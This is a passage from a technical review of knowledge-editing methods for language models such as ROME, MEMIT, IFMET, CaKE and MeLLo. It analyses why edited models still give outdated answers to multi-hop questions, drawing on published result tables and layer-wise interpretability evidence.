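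The third question never mentions him. If the model has not identified Twitter's CEO as Dorsey by layer 5, its key there is very different from k*, and the edit has no effect. The model may identify Dorsey a few layers later and look up his citizenship in weights that ROME did not change. It would then answer "United States" after composing the two facts correctly, but with an out-of-date copy of the second. It could also give the same answer without ever identifying Dorsey, because Twitter and the United States appear together so often.

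### Three kinds of failure

Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT, and then asked the single-hop questions and the three wordings of each multi-hop question. They sorted failures into three classes:

- Single-hop failure: the model gets at least one of the single-hop questions wrong, so the edit itself did not work.
- Shortcut failure: every single-hop answer is right, but the model gives the old answer to the multi-hop question. These are the stale answers.
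- Other failure: every single-hop answer is right, and the multi-hop answer is wrong in some new way.

The table shows the share of all 3,000 items in each class. For successes, stale answers and other errors, an item counts if at least one of the three wordings produced that outcome, so the same item can appear in more than one column.

| Model | Method | Success | Single-hop failure | Stale answer | Other wrong answer |
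|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 23.0% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 8.9% | 39.9% | 14.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 9.0% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 20.0% | 43.6% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 12.2% | 25.4% | 24.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 12.6% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 53.7% |

Ju and colleagues summarize this as shortcuts causing about 20% of the failures. The 14.6% to 24.1% in the table are shares of items, though, and an item counts if it gave the old answer even once in three askings. Only 9% to 12% of items gave the old answer every time. If each asking is counted separately, old answers make up 13% to 19% of all wrong answers, or 21% to 32% if items where a single-hop question failed are left out. In every case, the most common failure after a working edit was a new wrong answer, which a direct link to the old answer does not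 explain.

Items with stale answers also had higher co-occurrence counts, especially those where the model gave the old answer to all three wordings. A direct link between subject and answer would produce this pattern, but so could the model's prior knowledge. A model can only return to an old answer it could give before the edit, which was true for fewer than half of the items, and it is most likely to have answered correctly about famous, frequently paired entities. The figures for frequent pairs, those with more than ten co-occurrences, fit this explanation. With MEMIT on Llama 2, stale answers rise from 21.6% of all items to 29.3% of the frequent ones, but successes also rise, from 12.6% to 17.5%. Both rates also rise for the other combinations of model and method. A fairer comparison would include only questions the model answered correctly before the edit and check whether frequent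 pairs still produce more stale answers.

### From the old answer to the direct link

After a knowledge edit, a model may answer each single-hop question correctly but still give the old answer to the multi-hop question. The argument for a direct link is that the model has the new fact, so it would have reached the new answer if it had gone through the chain. On this argument, it must instead have relied on a link between the subject and the old answer that formed in pretraining.

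A model counts as having the new fact if it passes a test in just one wording. He et al. reworded the questions about edited facts and found that GPT-J, edited with ROME at layer 5, answered 92.5% of them correctly when the edit concerned the first hop and 79.7% when it concerned the second. Some edits therefore pass the single-hop test but fail when the question is reworded, and a multi-hop question changes the wording substantially.

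Models also sometimes give the old answer as a guess. "United States" is a good guess for anyone's citizenship, and editing facts about Dorsey would not remove it. Ju and colleagues' second class therefore includes some relation–answer shortcuts, which depend on neither Twitter nor Dorsey.

The weakest step is the claim that a model answering hop by hop would have used the new fact. This assumes that the model stores each fact in one place, and that an edit that changes the answer to the single-hop question also changes the fact everywhere else.

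### The copy in the deeper layers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang and colleagues who invented Andoria) argue in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that this assumption is false. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model names Hartford as the capital of Spain, but it still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

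In GPT-J, logit lens readings at the last token of the prompt differed depending on whether the prompt named the subject. When it did, the subject showed no clear peak before the answer began to form. When the model had to infer the subject, as with Spain in the Picasso question, the trace of the subject peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24.

They then weakened the trace of the inferred subject at the last token and measured the change in the answer's probability. It fell clearly when they intervened in layers 17 to 19, while doing the same to an unrelated word had no significant effect. When they tested only the multilayer perceptrons, the effect appeared in layers 17 to 21. So GPT-J seems to look up the second fact in those layers, whereas the usual methods edit much earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues used PMET, a relative of MEMIT, which changed layers 3 to 8 and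 left Madrid stored in the deeper weights.

Newer models show a similar order of events. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the bridge entity at the last token of questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answer to the renminbi. These swaps worked 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B. This fits a late second lookup that depends on the bridge entity. An edit to the early layers would miss that lookup.

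The small models trained from scratch also had to store a separate copy of a fact for each hop, and no editing method is guaranteed to find both copies.

### Which hop the edit changes

A direct link between subject and answer and a copy of the second fact that the edit didn't reach both predict that the old answer will survive an edit to the second fact. Their predictions differ when the edit changes the first fact. A direct link from Twitter to the United States bypasses both facts, so the old answer should survive an edit to either one. Without such a link, an early-layer edit to the first fact acts where the model looks that fact up, so a model that composes the two facts should carry the new bridge entity forward to the unedited second fact.

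Editing late layers reverses this. The model looks up the first fact before it reaches the changed weights, but uses those weights to look up the second.

| Cause of the stale answer | Early-layer edit, first hop | Early-layer edit, second hop | Late-layer edit, first hop | Late-layer edit, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | Old answer | Old answer | Old answer | Old answer |
| Unreached copy | New answer | Old answer | Old answer | New answer |

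Zhang and colleagues ran the early-layer half of this comparison with PMET on two sets of about 300 two-hop questions, editing the first hop in one set and the second hop in the other. GPT-J then gave the new answer to 64.3% of the first set and 2.9% of the second. Before the edits, it had answered 50.6% and 41.7% of the original questions, so a difference in baseline accuracy does not by itself explain the gap. If direct subject–answer links had produced most of the original answers, the first-hop edits could not have changed so many of them.

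On the full 3,000 items, which include longer chains and several edits at once, Zhang and colleagues also counted how often GPT-J gave the old answer:

| Position of the edits | Old answer before editing | Old answer after editing | New answer before editing | New answer after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at the first hop | 38.4% | 23.6% | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| Ending at the last hop | 44.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 6.5% |

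Edits at the end of the chain barely changed the multi-hop answers. The model gave the new answer no more often than it had by chance before the edit. Edits at the start removed well over a third of the old answers, but the old answer remained in 23.6% of items. That figure is a rough upper bound on the share that direct links could explain in that group. The true share is probably lower, because it also includes failed edits and guesses that happened to match.

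The new-answer rate of 12.1% is surprisingly low compared with the 64.3% from the smaller test, probably because many items in the group that starts at the first hop also change the last fact. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 items in which an edited object is also the final answer, but Zhang and colleagues' group of edits ending at the last hop has only 786. Most of the difference must fall in the group that starts at the first hop, where an edit to the last fact would again miss the deeper copy.

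He et al. tested early and late edits by applying ROME to GPT-J at different layers. They used 240 questions with a first-hop edit and 359 with a second-hop edit. "Recall" is the share of reworded single-hop questions about the edited fact that the model answered correctly.

| Edited layer | First-hop edit: recall | First-hop edit: two-hop accuracy | Second-hop edit: recall | Second-hop edit: two-hop accuracy |
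|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

At later layers, first-hop edits work less well and second-hop edits work better, although recall of the edited fact collapses in both cases. The drop in recall hides much of this effect. Dividing two-hop accuracy by recall gives 4.9% for second-hop edits at layer 5 and 35.6% at layer 20. A direct link between subject and answer does not explain why the two kinds of edit show opposite trends.

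Yao and colleagues report the same contrast. ROME did worse on edits to the second hop, while WISE, which adds new weights in the later layers, did worse on edits to the first. MEND changes the last three layers, which may also be why it had the highest success rate in Ju and colleagues' tests, since about 62% of the items have an edit whose object is the final answer.

There is therefore strong evidence, at least for GPT-J and early-layer edits, that old answers can come from a copy of the fact that the edit did not reach. Ju and colleagues' figures of 14.6% to 24.1% do not show what share of questions models answer through direct links, because the totals combine edits at every position. Their Dorsey item, for example, edits the second hop, where an unreached copy would explain the answer "United States" as well as a direct link would. Their example of the next Olympic Games would be a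 better test, because moving the Games from Japan to France changes the first hop. If an early-layer edit succeeded and the model still said "Asia", an unreached copy would be a much less likely cause.

*Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, a 2024 paper, proposes a third cause, that the old single-hop fact survives alongside the new one and pulls the model back to the old answer. As direct evidence, it reports that the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens after the edit in 46% of cases. On this account, the model returns the old answer because the new fact is too weak when the question is indirect, regardless of where in the model each fact is stored.

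The pattern also depends on the editing method. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies fine-tuning and finds that the difficult questions are those in which an unedited fact follows the edited one. If the edit changes the last fact, fine-tuning has trained the model to produce the answer itself. If it changes an earlier fact, the model has learned to produce the new bridge entity as an answer but not to look up the next fact from it. An old answer after a first-hop edit is therefore weaker evidence of a direct link between subject and answer with fine-tuning than it would be with ROME.

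### Erasing the neurons behind the old answer

Ju and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts themselves. For each frequent pair, they used the attribution method from their overlap test to find the neurons that mattered for the multi-hop question in all three wordings, and set those neurons to zero. They then compared the edited models before and after the erasure:

| Model | Method | Stale answers | At least one wording right | All three wordings right |
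|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 25.8% → 25.4% | 29.2% → 29.6% | 19.6% → 18.4% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 18.8% → 17.5% | 13.7% → 15.8% | 8.6% → 8.4% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 25.9% → 22.1% | 12.5% → 14.1% | 8.0% → 8.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 31.1% → 21.5% | 25.0% → 23.8% | 10.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 32.1% → 25.4% | 17.7% → 19.2% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 29.3% → 22.1% | 17.5% → 20.1% | 7.1% → 6.7% |

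Stale answers fell in every row, with large drops for Llama 2. Success rose in five rows and fell for Llama 2 with MEND. However, the share of items that the model got right in all three wordings fell in five of the six rows, so most of the gains come from items where the model now gets one of the three wordings right.

Ju and colleagues say that erasure makes the model reason along the correct path. If it did, new answers should replace the old ones. The percentages fit a set of 1,053 items, each asked three times, for a total of 3,159 askings. For Llama 2 with MEMIT, old answers fell by 231 after the erasure, from 734 to 503, while correct answers rose by 21, from 386 to 407. On balance, other errors replaced roughly nine in ten of the lost old answers.

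The method also cannot distinguish removing the shortcut from suppressing the answer. It selects neurons that raise the probability of the multi-hop answer. Some of these will promote "United States" regardless of the prompt, so zeroing them makes that answer less likely whether it came from Twitter, from a copy of Dorsey's citizenship that the edit missed, or from a guess. A useful control would zero the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Another would ask the altered model unrelated questions with the same answer, such as which country Chicago is in. If it started getting those wrong, the erasure would have damaged its general ability to name the United States rather than the link to Twitter in particular.

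Ju and colleagues present the erasure mainly as a test of their hypothesis. They call it impractical as a fix because it would require finding and erasing neurons for every multi-hop fact. They spent about 250 GPU hours on this part.

Erasing the old single-hop fact more directly targets the residue that He and colleagues saw. In the 2024 erasure paper, stronger erasure steadily reduced the number of old answers, but past a certain strength it may also have disrupted the model and weakened its reasoning.

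### Editing the later layers as well

If the old answer survives because the model stores a second copy of the fact, one remedy is to edit that copy too. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, makes the usual early-layer edit and then a second one in layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J. The second edit uses a two-hop prompt that leads to the fact indirectly, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", with Hartford as the new answer.

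When the edited fact was the last hop, the model gave the new answer 6.5% of the time with PMET and 33.4% with IFMET, while the old answer fell from 41.9% to 24.3%. IFMET's second edit uses a two-hop prompt on the deep layers, and both choices mattered. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%, but a single-hop prompt on the deep layers scored only 17.7%, and the two-hop prompt on the shallow layers scored 15.1%. Specificity, the share of neighbouring facts that the edit leaves unchanged, fell from 78.6% to 69.9%.

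An edit of this kind could create a new shortcut. Teaching a model that the capital of Barcelona's country is Hartford could store a composite fact about Barcelona as easily as a second copy of the fact about Spain. The Picasso question can detect this only if none of the edit prompts reached Spain through Picasso.

He et al. ran ROME on several layers separately, then loaded all the changed layers into one model. Editing layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 this way raised accuracy on second-hop edits to 39.8%, from 3.9% with layer 5 alone, but lowered accuracy on first-hop edits from 28.3% to 23.3%. Average accuracy across both kinds rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

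But specificity on CounterFact, a standard test of edits, fell from 76.3 to 17.0, so the model now usually applied the new fact to neighbouring subjects as well. That casts doubt on the 39.8%, because the new object in a second-hop edit is also the right answer to the two-hop question. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the model then answers "Spain" to most questions about where a building is, it will get "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" right without identifying the Burj Khalifa.

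With first-hop edits, the strong signal caused a different error, in which the model answers with the bridge entity. For example, after an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the tallest building is in should answer "France" but may answer "Eiffel Tower". He and colleagues measured this by removing the bridge entity from the model's candidate answers and counting how many more answers were correct. The bridge entity had blocked 3.2% of otherwise correct answers in unedited GPT-J, 29.8% after one edit at layer 5 and 55.8% after the six-layer edit. Many of Ju and colleagues' "other" failures may be this same error.

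### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) gives up on choosing layers. Yao and colleagues fine-tune all of them with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, on tasks that force the model to use the new fact in different ways. If PersonX's citizenship changes from Switzerland to Japan, the training text includes three kinds of example:

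- Plain statements that PersonX is a citizen of Japan.
- A puzzle in which PersonX and two others wear clothes of different colours and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. The model must work out who the person is before it recalls the fact, which should put the fact in later layers.
- A puzzle in which Japan is on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, and the model has to say on which page PersonX's country appears. Here the model recalls the fact first and then uses it.

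The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training doesn't reveal the answers to the test questions. The idea is similar to the earlier use of text about coloured cities, which helped models learn invented capitals.

Yao and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3 8B with the MQuAKE-CF questions:

| Method | Where the new fact goes | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
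| No edit | – | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| ROME | One early layer | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| MEMIT | Several early layers | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| WISE | Added weights in late layers | 38.2% | 24.0% |
| IFMET | Early and late layers | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| LoRA on plain statements | All layers | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | All layers | 90.6% | 57.3% |

The IFMET figure comes from Yao and colleagues' reimplementation, because IFMET's code was not public. CaKE also did little damage to the model's other abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 63.0, and its score on school mathematics problems rose slightly.

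The simple approach, LoRA with plain statements, worked much better on larger models. On Llama 3 70B, it scored 53.2% and CaKE scored 65.4%. On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, the two were close, at 90.6% and 94.6%. The failures that made editing look hopeless in 2023 were partly due to the small size of the models.

The 57.3% and 65.4% scores still need to be split by the position of the edit. In 62% of the items, an edited object is the final answer, so a model that repeated the answer from its last edit could score up to 62% with no reasoning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested only questions where an unedited fact follows the edited one. On 213 such questions for each of three models, ordinary fine-tuning and CaKE each answered only about 30% correctly. LEGIBLE, the paper's proposed method, did better than the unedited model had done on the original chains. This is the best result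 so far on these harder questions, but the test set is small and nobody else seems to have replicated the result yet.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

One way to avoid the problem of copies is to leave the weights alone. Zhong and colleagues' own proposal, MeLLo, stores each edit as a sentence in a searchable list and has the model answer in stages:

1. The model breaks off the first sub-question, such as "Who is the chief executive of Twitter?", and gives a tentative answer.
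2. A search tool finds the stored edit most similar to the sub-question.
3. The model checks whether the stored edit contradicts its answer, and if so uses the edit.
4. It moves on to the next sub-question, here about Jack Dorsey's citizenship, and the search turns up "Latvia".

Because the model never has to answer the whole question in one run, a link between Twitter and the United States has little chance to affect the answer. On the MQuAKE-CF questions, MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J, close to the unedited model's score on the original questions, and 52.1% with GPT-3.5. These scores fell to 14.2% and 30.9%, respectively, when all the subset's edits were stored at once, because MeLLo then had to find every relevant edit among thousands. On real changes, the GPT-3.5 score fell only from 91.1% with single items to 85.5% with the full list.

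MeLLo depends heavily on the model following its prompts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it scored 16.1% with Llama 3 8B but only 6.4% with the much stronger 70B version, which suggests the prompt format is more of a problem than the memory. *Reason-KE++* (2025) identifies two further weaknesses of methods that, like MeLLo, split a question into parts. They do little to check the intermediate steps, so a model can take a shortcut within its written procedure, and they often fail to account for irrelevant edits in the list, which can mislead the model. Reason-KE, the method in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, has the model reason through the supplied edits in one explicit chain and handles such distractors better.

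Storing facts outside the weights is also the only one of these approaches that outsiders can use on commercial models, whose weights they cannot change.

### Writing the steps out after an edit

Chain of thought should help whether the old answer survives through a direct link between subject and answer or through a copy of the fact that the edit didn't reach. Once the model has written "Jack Dorsey", layer 5 can compute the key that ROME changed, and the second hop becomes an ordinary single-hop question.

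In Zhong and colleagues' tests, having GPT-J write out the steps raised its multi-hop accuracy from 7.4% to 19.9% after ROME edits, and from 7.0% to 11.8% after MEMIT edits. The improvement was larger for MEND on real changes, from 16.0% to 38.2%. Every edited model was still less accurate than the unedited one.

Zhang and colleagues found that after PMET edits to the last hop, GPT-J gave the old answer to 41.9% of the questions when it answered directly and to 43.2% when it wrote out its steps. This is harder to explain, because writing down the bridge entity should have led the model to use the edited fact. GPT-J may be too weak to benefit, since chain of thought did not help it on the unedited MQuAKE-CF questions either (39.5% with it, 40.5% without). The edit may also fail to apply when the bridge entity's name appears in the middle of longer reasoning.

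The model's written steps could distinguish these cases. If the model writes "Jack Dorsey is a citizen of the United States", it has identified the right person but recalled the old fact, so the edit did not change what it recalled at that step. If it writes "Jack Dorsey is a citizen of Latvia" but still answers "United States", a direct association between Twitter and the United States becomes a strong candidate for the cause.
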